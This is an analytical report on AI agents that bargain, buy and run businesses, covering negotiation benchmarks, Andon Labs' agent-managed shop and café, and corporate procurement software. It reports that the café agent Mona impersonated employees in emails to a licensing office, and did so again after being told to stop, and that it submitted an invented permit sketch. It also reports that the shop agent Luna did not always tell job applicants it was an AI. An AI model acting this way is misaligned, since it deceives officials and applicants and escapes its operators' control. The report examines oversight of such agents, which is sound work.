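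The models agreed 98.9% of the time and created 95.4% of the possible value, but needed almost three rounds. The prompts made deals lose value with each extra round. At a 10% loss per round, a deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value. After these losses, the agents kept 66% of the possible value, against 96% in the equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test. A round between two agents takes seconds, so a real company would lose far less from extra rounds.

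They also had two OpenAI models of different strength bargain with each other. This table gives the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing of GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025:

| | Supplier uses GPT-5-mini | Supplier uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

The buyer and the supplier each do better with GPT-5.2, whichever model the other uses, so both have a reason to upgrade. Once both have done so, the buyer's share is four percentage points lower than when neither had, even though the buyer has paid for a better model. The total to be divided changes only a little. If the buyer alone went back to the old model, its share would fall by another 2.7 points.

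Models from different vendors don't fall into a single ranking of this kind, and a model that scores well on general tests can still negotiate weakly. Against the other two top models, Gemini-3-Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller.

The prompt affected the outcome more than the model did. Buyers got 71% of the surplus when the prompts described the supplier as the impatient side, and 40% when the buyer was. A company can easily write any level of patience into its own agent's prompt. But in the experiment both agents received each other's patience as a fact, and a real supplier has no reason to believe what a buyer's agent claims about the buyer's patience.

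### Deals worse than no deal

One reason to have a person approve contracts is to prevent ones that lose money. These are worse than contracts that split the surplus badly, which still leave the company better off than before.

Zhu and colleagues told their agents to refuse any deal over budget or below cost. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from September 2024, went over budget as a buyer in 12% of cases and sold below cost in 8%. GPT-3.5 did each about 6% of the time. o3 was the strongest negotiator overall but still went over budget in 2.7% of cases, so an agent that bargains well doesn't necessarily keep to its limits. Buyers went over budget only when the budget was lower than the retail price.

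Generous budgets led some buying agents to tell the seller how much they could spend and then pay more than the list price. Agents with large budgets also got smaller discounts, though this may be partly because agents with small budgets could only complete a purchase at a large discount.

In the supply-contract experiment, Liang and Xu found that each vendor's weakest model accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time on average. The middle models did so 0.6% of the time, and the three strongest never did when each bargained with a copy of itself. When the strongest models from different vendors met, three of 1,440 contracts lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

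GPT-4o-mini's results varied widely across these studies. It had the lowest rate of budget breaches in the 2025 experiment, at 0.36%, and never agreed to a bad deal in TERMS-Bench, but 36% of its contracts in the supply-contract experiment lost money. This is probably because the first two tests only required it to compare a price with a limit, while in the third a buyer had to work out expected sales when demand was uncertain. A company that tests an agent with simple price limits may therefore learn little about how it handles contracts whose profit is harder to calculate.

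Better models reduce the value of having a person check for such losses. Suppose a loss-making contract costs the company $300 on average, and a clerk who catches every such contract costs $20 per contract checked. If the agent fails 19.2% of the time, the check prevents about $58 of losses per contract, well above its cost. If the agent fails 0.6% of the time, the check prevents only $1.80, and a sensible company would stop doing it even if it had no rivals.

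Deals can still be checked when there is no human clerk. Liang and Xu recommend that software verify the profit of both parties before a weaker model can sign. This is easy when the cost, price and likely demand are all known, but the software wouldn't detect that a pump's seal dissolves in the solvent it carries, or that the supplier is a fraud.

### A simulated year in business

Fraud is a large part of the longest of these tests, *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026). In it, 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. All the models date from 2026, the newest from that summer. Each agent researched the market, bargained with suppliers, set prices, shipped orders, handled returns and managed its cash. Each completed five runs, for a total of 90.

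The suppliers' prices and customers' purchases followed fixed rules, based partly on data from Alibaba's shopping sites. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were dishonest. Some inflated their prices, some delivered only 60% to 70% of an order, and some sent defective goods.

| Model | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Share of order spending that went to dishonest suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
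| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | 805 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130 | 12.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, which the rules defined as ten days in a row with a negative bank balance. Two of them were Claude Opus 4.6 runs. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17, before any money from sales had come in. Sales revenue took nine days to clear and then stayed in a separate account until the agent withdrew it. Across all the runs, agents were overdrawn on 177 days, and on 66 of those days the separate account already held enough to cover the shortfall. A bookkeeper who checked both balances once a week could have fixed those cases in a minute. The harder cases came from stock the agent had bought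 and couldn't sell.

Companies that choose AI agents by profit could end up with quite careless ones. On profit alone, they would pick GPT-5.6 Sol, which came 16th of 18 models at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best and lost almost nothing to fraud, but finished with less than a fifth of the leader's assets. The two biggest earners also kept the smallest cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt.

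GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs. If those two runs ended with nearly nothing, the other three averaged about 1.17 million yuan. A manager who looked only at the surviving businesses would think GPT-5.5 was almost as good as the leader and would miss the bankruptcies.

The agents also learned little from experience. On repeat orders of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models paid more than if the prices they had already won had come in random order. Of the agents' 1,141 deals with dishonest suppliers, 943 were part of repeat dealings with the same supplier over the same item. The models had a note-taking tool but used it in only about 2% of their actions.

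A human check would seem worthwhile here, since a buyer who kept a list of bad suppliers could have prevented many of the repeat losses. But the simulation makes fraud harder to trace than it usually is in a real warehouse. It mixed defective goods from one supplier with good ones from another, and nobody could complain, demand a refund or sue. Fan and colleagues also compare the models only with one another, so we can't tell how a human shopkeeper would have done.

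With only five runs per model and results that vary this much, the order of models with similar averages could easily change. Most of the team work at Alibaba, whose own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came first among the models with openly available weights.

### A better agent or a shorter review

Rivals have a clear reason to upgrade their agents. In the supply-contract experiment, a supplier facing a GPT-5.2 buyer would raise its share of the surplus from 48% to 62% by moving from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2. On a contract with a $2,000 surplus, it would gain about $290. It would gain this whether or not a manager reads the contract before signing it, so a supplier can upgrade its agent and still require human approval.

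A buyer who waits for human approval can lose an offer that is only briefly available, for example when a supplier sells its last pump to the first buyer who commits. None of the five studies included this kind of race. Their agents dealt with one opponent at a time, or with suppliers who had no other customers.

The number of contracts matters too. A company that spends half an hour reviewing each of 10,000 small purchases a year needs 5,000 hours of review, the work of about three full-time employees. It might reasonably choose bounded autonomy, letting its agent sign for purchases below $1,000 and having its reviewers check the rest.

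The experiments don't measure how much time or business a company would gain by dropping approval, because they never compare agents with and without it. Liang and Xu left out the approval layers, cost databases and human sign-offs that surround commercial systems to see what the models did unaided. This is a sensible way to test a model, but it means the 19.2% loss rate describes an agent working alone, not the losses a company would have with its usual controls in place.

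Some of the opponents were also easier to deal with than many real suppliers. In the supply-contract experiment, the two models nearly always reached agreement, whereas a human sales manager can stop answering, remember a past insult or refuse on principle to bargain with software. Tests against rule-based opponents can instead underrate an agent, because they don't measure its ability to charm or trick a real supplier.

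Nothing in these tests was legally binding. An agent that overspent left nobody in debt, and no director had to explain a bad contract to shareholders or a court. In a real company, those consequences are a large part of why someone with authority wants to review a deal before the company commits to it.

AI agents' skill at bargaining also doesn't show that companies let them do it. Walmart was already using software from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers in 2022, before any of the stronger models in these studies existed. Other companies may wait years before using agents that already outperform their clerks.

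### Drafting environmental reviews

There is less evidence on permits, and it concerns work in which less is delegated to AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and the resulting documents can be very long. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and OpenAI built a test called DraftNEPABench to see how well AI can draft parts of these documents.

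A draft permit document can't be scored against a reservation price, so someone has to judge its quality. Nineteen experts scored the drafts, and the developers estimated that AI could cut drafting time by up to about 15%. The tasks were well specified, and the AI was given the context it needed.

Those two conditions leave a good deal of work to people. In a real review, somebody must first decide which questions the document should address and find the relevant surveys, maps and earlier decisions. If nobody supplies the survey that records a rare bird's nesting site, the draft may read well and still leave out the most important fact. An expert who scores the draft against the same documents might not notice the omission.

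The saving is also modest as a share of the whole process. If drafting takes up 40% of a review, a 15% saving in drafting time shortens the review by 6%. The rest of the time goes on fieldwork, consultation, public comment and waiting for decisions. The federal permit tools already in use may save a different amount on live cases, where the documents are incomplete and the questions keep changing.

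In this test, the AI prepares text and an official decides what to do with it, so the test offers no evidence about removing the official. Faster drafting could still affect how carefully officials read. If drafting takes 15% less time, the same staff can produce about 18% more drafts. Unless the agency also adds reviewers, each reviewer will have about 15% less time per draft.

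## Case reports of AI agents running small businesses

Andon Labs, a start-up of about ten people with offices in San Francisco and Stockholm, has put agents in charge of real businesses, where they deal with suppliers, permit offices and staff. In the experiments described above, nothing an agent agreed to bound a real company.

In a trial called Project Vend, which began in early 2025, an AI agent named Claudius ran a small shop inside Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and that it kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where the same drink was free. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. In Project Vend's second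 phase, the agent had a better model and proper inventory tools, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and impostors.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses that involve nearly all of the human steps, whereas a shop in a client's lunchroom involves few. Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, is managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Café, in Stockholm, is managed by an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini.

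### Leases, utilities and permits

People signed the leases for both businesses. In San Francisco, the founders committed to three years at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). They then gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. In Stockholm, they signed the lease before sending it to Mona, the AI agent there. Mona used it to list tasks in order of urgency, including the food registration, the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona also set up the electricity and internet contracts, according to an Associated Press report cited by Sprudge.

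The two businesses differ most on permits. Only the café is evidence that an agent can get a permit, because Mona applied for permission to handle food and to put tables outside. For Luna's shop, Andon Labs obtained the permits itself, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article.

The café needed a police permit for its outdoor tables, and the police take applications through a website. Mona's first application included a sketch of the seating that it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. No one at the café seems to have checked the sketch before the police did. The error was fairly easy to catch because an officer can compare a drawing with the street, but an invented figure for a ventilation system's capacity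 might have passed.

Mona could use that website only because it didn't require BankID, the electronic ID Swedes use to log in to banks and public services. Banks issue BankID to individuals, so an agent can't have its own, and a person has to log in to any service that requires it. It is unclear how many of the café's other registrations required BankID. The login is also a weak check if the person doesn't read what the agent has prepared.

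Mona got around a different human requirement by impersonating an Andon Labs employee when it wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. Andon Labs told it to stop. According to PYMNTS, Mona then did the same in another employee's name.

The agent's use of an employee's name to sign emails to officials is worse than nominal approval, in which a person at least signs. The officials had reason to think the employee was responsible for the emails, but the employee hadn't written them. The second offence matters more than the first because it shows that an instruction was not enough to control the agent. A filter that blocked outgoing mail signed with an employee's name would probably have stopped both.

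These cases provide very little evidence on tax. Business Today (2026) credits Mona with managing the café's accounts, but that is a different job from filing a tax return. Andon Labs formally employs the staff at both businesses, so the company is responsible for reporting and paying payroll taxes, whoever fills in the forms.

### Suppliers

Both agents could find suppliers and place orders without help. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice archived on Gwern's website, claims that Luna made consignment deals with local artists within the first thirteen days. Luna also found contractors on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It once picked a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because the menu of locations was in alphabetical order.

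Neither agent was good at judging how much to buy or when. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for a menu of fresh sandwiches. It also bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

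Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to make expensive emergency purchases, one of which arrived at five in the morning and brought a barista in on his day off. In one 48-hour stretch it placed ten orders with the same supplier of disposables, wasting $106 on delivery. No single order looked alarming, so a manager approving each one might well have let them all through. A spending limit wouldn't have caught them either, but a rule allowing one order per supplier per day would have.

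### People who take orders from an agent

Luna and Mona both needed people to carry things, make coffee and watch for shoplifters. Both advertised on the job site Indeed, and Mona also used LinkedIn; neither used a special marketplace for agents. Luna made some offers after a single phone call of five to fifteen minutes. One of Mona's baristas thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April, but got the job after a half-hour interview with the AI, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on the news agency AFP. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, on the grounds that saying so in a job listing would put good candidates off.

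People still carry out the plan, as the argument for design-only AI requires, but they now take instructions from the system they were supposed to check. They sometimes refuse. One clerk at the shop told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that he ignores Luna when it sends him to the back room, because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But the baristas objected to the eggs after Mona had paid for them, and staff see only the part of the business that reaches the shop floor, so they had no chance to object to an email to the alcohol office.

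The clerks also risk unusually little by refusing Luna's requests, because Andon Labs guarantees their pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. A clerk whose hours or wages depended on Luna would probably agree to check the back room.

The agents can also stop people from doing simple work. When two psychiatrists from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the clerk wasn't authorised to take payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

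People had the final say in the shop's first dismissal, although Lukas Petersson, one of the two founders, told Fortune (2026) that the businesses have zero human "decision-makers". The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In the terms used for the pilot plant, the agent did some of the labour, while people kept the check and the authority.

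Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Opinions of the agents as managers vary. Some of the shop's workers called the experience "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. A barista in Stockholm told Swedish reporters that Mona was surprisingly good and gave him more freedom than his previous cafés had, though he has also complained about late-night messages and mistakes over leave.

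### The money

Neither business has made a profit. The shop had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it in April. Luna expected to be profitable within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna also estimated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day, or $15,000 a month. Half of that would go on rent, and two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost about $6,900, leaving roughly $600 for stock and everything else. Unless Luna meant $500 a day after paying for the goods, its estimate was much too low.

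A reporter for the local news site SFGate found that by September the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000 and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500, and the shop had few customers to cover the wages. The displayed balance therefore probably leaves out some costs, and the true loss may be larger than $40,000.

The café took 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. Mona made two inventive deals in that time. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that people could exchange for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both payments, they made up more than a quarter of it. In May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) put sales since the opening at just over $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left.

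The café still had no profit in November, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report. Mona was by then running on a newer OpenAI model. Over the summer it had noticed that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, and it stopped ordering any fresh food. The only food left was a chocolate ball in plastic wrapping, and lunchtime customers were walking out. The report's details need some caution, because it gives June as the opening month, while other reports and its own account of the staff point to April. If the report is right, a newer model did not prevent a mistake that a human manager would be unlikely to keep up for months.

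Andon Labs is more hopeful. In its September post, which appears in French in *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, the company blames the early losses on rent and wages and reports that the businesses improved in quality as new models came out.

These accounts provide little evidence about whether a company with an agent in charge would beat one without. Nobody ran a comparison gift shop on the same street with a human manager and the same $100,000, and plenty of new shops lose money in their first months. Novelty also helps sales, since Euronews (2026) found that many of the café's customers come to see the AI. Jay Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. If he is right, the marketing could justify the shop's losses to the company even if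 the shop does badly as a business.

Mona impersonated colleagues at least twice, but two businesses are too few to estimate how often an agent in another café, or even the same agent with a different model, would do so. One case is enough to show that an agent can handle a food business's registration, arrange its electricity and get a permit from a police authority, with people supplying the lease and the legal identity. Most of the detail comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in its agents looking both capable and entertaining.

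### The people who never agreed to take part

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks it is unethical to run such trials on people who have not agreed to them. The baristas knew whom they were working for, but the police officer who had to deal with an invented sketch had no choice, and neither did the suppliers who received several emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever Mona tried to undo a mistake. Willison wants the operators to approve any outgoing action that affects other people.

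Andon Labs' main defence is that businesses like these are coming anyway. The founders say they would rather run the first ones themselves, watching every interaction and measuring how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. Hanna Petersson, of the company's technical team, told AFP that they want to see which ethical questions arise when an AI employs people before such employment becomes common. Another reason, given in the September post, is to find out whether AI systems can acquire resources on their own by running companies. An AI with bad aims could fund them this way.

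Willison's proposal would limit the research less than it might seem. If a person had read Mona's application before it went out, Andon Labs would still have learned that Mona invents sketches, and the police would not have had to deal with the application. The same is true of the emails to the alcohol office. Andon Labs would lose evidence of how outsiders respond, such as whether the police notice an invented sketch. The experiment would also be somewhat less realistic, because an agent that needs approval for every message is no longer running the business alone.

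Andon Labs is sceptical of human approval in general. Its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and describes automated control as its research aim. The company's own record only partly supports this doubt. People caught the forgotten attendance policy, the eggs and the sketch, though two of them only after the agent had acted. The automated monitoring did not stop Mona from using a second colleague's name.

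In September, Andon Labs began offering its software to others as Pion, a research preview with a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, a phone line, a browser and access to bank accounts. According to the Russian report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), users can step in at any level but only have to set a general direction. These users may not watch their agents as closely as Andon Labs does, and they have less reason to publish what goes wrong.

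## AI purchasing and contract negotiation in companies and governments

Since about 2021, some large companies have let software negotiate with suppliers, though with far less freedom than Andon Labs gave Luna and Mona. The software bargains over a few contract terms, within limits that a buyer sets beforehand. In most documented cases it comes from Pactum, a California-based start-up founded in 2019.

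### How an automated negotiation runs

Suppose the solvent company buys €20,000 of filter cartridges a year and pays for them after 60 days. A buyer first tells the software which terms are negotiable and which trades the company would accept. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* gives typical trades, such as paying earlier in return for a discount, or promising 60 days' written notice instead of keeping the right to cancel at any time.

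The software then contacts a person at the supplier, usually by chat, and offers to pay 30 days sooner for a 1% discount. The supplier can accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. The software may accept a counter-offer within the buyer's limits and refers any other to the buyer. According to Pactum's sales page *Capture savings*, customers can set different limits for each region or category, and the system records every offer and sends the agreed terms to the customer's software. Some companies then have a person approve the contract, while others treat the buyer's limits as sufficient approval.

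Both sides can gain from such a trade. If the solvent company borrows at 5% a year, paying 30 days early costs it about €82 and the discount saves it €200, so it gains about €118. If the supplier borrows at 15%, getting the money early is worth about €247 to it, so it gains about €47 after giving the discount.

The tools in the MIT Sloan Management Review article, which describes practice up to 2023, were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave the same result. A supplier couldn't persuade such a program to exceed its limit, whereas some of the language models in the bargaining experiments accepted contracts that lost money. Approving each contract by hand therefore adds little, because the buyer has already accepted every outcome the program can reach. The danger is that the buyer sets the wrong limit, because these programs can run 2,000 negotiations at once and would repeat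 the mistake in all of them.

### Why small contracts come first

A company typically spends 80% of its purchasing budget on 20% of its suppliers. Much of the rest is *tail spend*, the many small purchases that buyers have no time to negotiate. For these, buyers usually offer suppliers a standard contract to take or leave.

Buyers neglect small contracts because negotiating them can cost more than it saves. If a negotiation takes a buyer ten hours at €60 an hour and saves 1.5%, it pays for itself only on contracts above €40,000. If software can do it for €20, the threshold falls to about €1,300. Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing start-up Lio, claims that companies without agents don't care about purchases under $50,000, according to 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, a Chinese report on a podcast from October 2026. Genuine Cable Group, an American company with 1,200 employees and tens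 of thousands of suppliers, planned in 2023 to use a chatbot on deals as small as $10,000 a year.

Keil, who sells these agents, argues that even an imperfect one carries almost no risk because the alternative is no negotiation. That is roughly true of the price if the agent can only improve on the standard contract, but less true of the buyer's relationship with the supplier. A small supplier that agrees to wait another month for its money may run short of cash or stop bidding. *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a Thunderbird School of Global Management teaching case on Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships alongside the gains.

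In tail spend, the software mostly does work that nobody was doing before, so its spread there is weak evidence of whether companies will remove human checks. The companies in the MIT Sloan Management Review article also kept an important check before any automated bargaining. They vetted suppliers, and the managers who needed the goods set the requirements. At that stage, someone at the solvent company could specify a pump seal that the solvent won't dissolve.

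### What Walmart has done

In the best-known trial, at Walmart Canada, Pactum's chatbot negotiated for three months with small suppliers of things that Walmart uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and vehicle services. Five buyers took part, along with staff from finance, treasury and legal. Remko van Hoek and co-authors, one of them Walmart's head of strategic sourcing, described the trial in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022, and Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) also reports their results.

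The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. The trial was small: Walmart invited 100 suppliers and 89 took part, so 64% means between 57 and 64 agreements. It had no comparison group, but the old terms are a fair baseline for contracts that buyers would not otherwise have renegotiated.

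Later figures are higher, but they don't all measure the same thing. By 2023 the average saving was 3%, and 68% of suppliers reached a deal. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes the 3% figure to Pactum. The MIT Sloan Management Review article reports average savings of 7% to 10% from Walmart's chatbot. It also reports that Walmart International gained 5% or more on over $7 billion of spending, but that total covers all automated negotiation, including online auctions in which suppliers underbid one another, which predate AI agents and don't require them.

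Walmart extended the chatbot to the United States, Chile and South Africa, according to ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*. The company also expanded its use from the smallest suppliers to mid-sized ones, transport rates and some goods for resale. By 2025, according to Revilla and Saenz's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025), Walmart was using AI to agree replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. They call this stage fully autonomous, but the software works within set limits, so it is bounded autonomy in the terms used for the pilot plant. This is the clearest documented case of a large company dropping human approval of individual contracts, although Revilla and Saenz don't report how many contracts it covers.

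Public evidence on Walmart in 2026 is thinner. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) relies on Pactum's website for the claim that Walmart has used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms with thousands of suppliers. Walmart's own account of its AI agents, *Technology*, covers shopping, merchandising and the supply chain but does not mention supplier negotiation, perhaps because Walmart does not want to advertise it. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) says Walmart, Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI to make binding deals at large scale, but it cites no evidence.

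### Maersk and other companies

Maersk uses negotiation software mainly to hire trucks. While a ship is still at sea, about two weeks from port, the software contacts local truckers and agrees rates for the onward journeys, according to FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*. A human expert at Maersk approves the final agreement. Walmart and Maersk are both early customers of Pactum, and they have chosen different levels of delegation. (Maersk is not a neutral witness. EnkiAI's *Maersk AI Strategy 2025*, a market-research page, lists its venture arm among Pactum's investors in 2024.)

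Maersk also uses software from Keelvar to compare bids. It completed 200 requests for proposals in the first month, according to Procurement Magazine (2026).

| Company | What the software does | Level of delegation | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Agrees replenishment terms on low-margin items | Bounded autonomy | Revilla and Saenz |
| Maersk | Negotiates trucking rates | Case-by-case approval | Revilla and Saenz |
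| Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom | Negotiates maintenance and operations contracts | Bounded autonomy on routine terms, with people taking critical decisions | Revilla and Saenz |
| Advanced Micro Devices | Marks up non-disclosure agreements | Bounded autonomy | Revilla and Saenz |
| Honeywell | Negotiates payment terms, rebates and discounts | Bounded autonomy | Pactum only |
| SUEZ | Reviews internal purchase requests | Bounded autonomy | Pactum only |
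| Ahold Delhaize USA | Negotiates with selected suppliers | Unclear, still a pilot | Its manager and Pactum |

Two accounts of a project at Ahold Delhaize USA, a supermarket group, differ on how autonomous the AI's negotiations are. In CPOStrategy's *How Ahold Delhaize USA and Pactum are bringing agentic AI* (2026), Sean Sieper, a manager at the group, describes "piloting AI-supported negotiations with select suppliers", while Pactum's head of sales speaks of delivering autonomous negotiations. Sieper's account is safer to rely on because he has less to gain from exaggerating. Pactum also claims that the group saw a return within weeks, but gives no amount.

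The Honeywell figures come entirely from the vendor, Pactum. In *How Enterprise Procurement Leaders Are Putting AI to Work*, Pactum claims more than 2,500 negotiations covering over $500 million of spending, or about $200,000 each. If these figures are right, Honeywell has used the software well beyond the purchases that Keil describes as neglected.

Pactum reports one saving of $65,000 with no buyer involved and payment terms that are 10% better, but it gives no total saving. If Honeywell now pays after 66 days instead of 60, holding $500 million a year for six extra days at 5% interest is worth about $410,000, or less than 0.1% of the spending.

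### When the software does the checking

At SUEZ, a water and waste company, a buyer used to check the supplier, category and price of each employee's purchase request. Pactum claims that its software now reviews every request, which has eliminated 80% of the manual reviews and cut the time the process takes by 90%. It also says that reviews that used to take days now take under 90 seconds.

These vendor figures are hard to reconcile. If one request in five still waited as long for a buyer as before, the average time could fall by at most 80%. A 90% reduction means that the remaining manual cases also became faster, or that the two figures describe different sets of requests. When Pactum (2026) launched the product in March, it called the work at SUEZ's British business a pilot. SUEZ's head of procurement there praised the results but gave no numbers.

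Software may well be better than a busy buyer at comparing a quoted price with an agreed price list, because it checks every line. It would do worse at judging something no rule covers, such as whether a project still needs the goods. Buyers may not have checked that either, so how much SUEZ has lost depends on how often its buyers used to refuse requests for reasons outside the rules. Pactum doesn't publish that figure.

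Pactum's software can also correct a purchase request and then approve it. Many finance departments don't let one person do both, because separating the jobs helps prevent fraud and mistakes. An organisation could restore that separation by having different software check the corrected requests, or by having people review a sample of them.

### Agents that buy software

In November 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, added an "agent mode" to AWS Marketplace, its online shop for business software (AWS, 2025). Agent mode mainly did drafting work, comparing products and producing a purchasing proposal that the customer's own staff could then approve.

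A year later, AWS began letting customers give an AI agent a budget for certain products, allow it to buy without waiting for approval, and write rules that send other purchases to a person (Shao 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs the marketplace, gives the example of an agent building a website that needs a sign-in service. The agent could start a free trial, or pay for a month, and have a prototype working before anyone has looked at the purchase. "You shouldn't have to approve that," he told *Fortune*. He added that companies can choose to have a person handle every purchase.

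A sign-in service might cost very little per month but handle every customer's password. A spending limit restricts only the price of a purchase, which can be a poor guide to the damage it could do. The categories an agent is permitted to buy from matter more here. A careful company could let its agent buy fonts freely but have it send anything that touches customer data to the security staff.

Reviews by those security staff cause much of the delay. In a survey by the review site G2, 39% of business software buyers named security reviews as the biggest source of delay after they had chosen a vendor, so commercial pressure in this market falls heavily on a safeguard. AWS is working with two companies, Drata and Vanta, that automate part of the review. Drata's chief executive says that a review may test a vendor against 50 or 60 requirements and take weeks of emails, and that an agent cuts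 this to minutes. For each requirement, the agent quotes the passage in the vendor's documents that supports its answer.

The quotations let a person properly check the agent's work in about two hours, reading 60 of them at two minutes each. If the reviewer signs after five minutes, the approval is nominal. The agent also depends on documents that the seller chose to share, so it may miss a weakness that none of them mentions.

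Yanchyshyn justifies offering agents this freedom by arguing that AI tools change from week to week and companies can't wait three months for the latest one. AWS also earns fees on sales through the marketplace, so it gains when customers buy sooner. Shao reports no results from customers. The launch shows only that bounded autonomy is available, since a company may leave every approval rule switched on.

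Sellers are automating too. In CIOL's *AWS Marketplace VP Matt Yanchyshyn On AI-Driven Procurement And Agent Mode*, Yanchyshyn describes a service that automatically generates price offers from rules the seller has written. If the buyer also used an agent, a small sale could go through without anyone on either side reviewing it. Vanta's Bill Fitzgerald expects a human to remain involved in any deal of seven figures or more.

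### Whether rivals forced the change

The public accounts of these deployments contain no direct evidence that any company adopted AI negotiation because a rival had. The closest thing to a test is in retail, where Walmart started in 2021 and its competitor Target said in April 2023 that it did not use AI to negotiate with suppliers, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech report based on Bloomberg. Target may have changed its mind since then. A former Amazon employee said in the same report that Amazon was trying to automate its bargaining.

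The savings from AI purchasing may be too small to force companies to adopt it. A retailer might spend 10% of its revenue on things it doesn't resell, with a fifth of that going to small suppliers. A 3% saving on those suppliers would equal 0.06% of revenue. If the retailer had a 4% profit margin, its profit would rise by 1.5%, which is worth having but wouldn't drive a slower competitor out of business.

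Keil claims that cutting purchasing costs by 1% raises profit as much as increasing sales by 10%. For a company that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, this is true only if its purchases equal its whole revenue. If purchases are half of revenue, the same cut adds as much profit as a 5% rise in sales. The cut also has to apply to everything the company buys, including the large contracts that people still negotiate.

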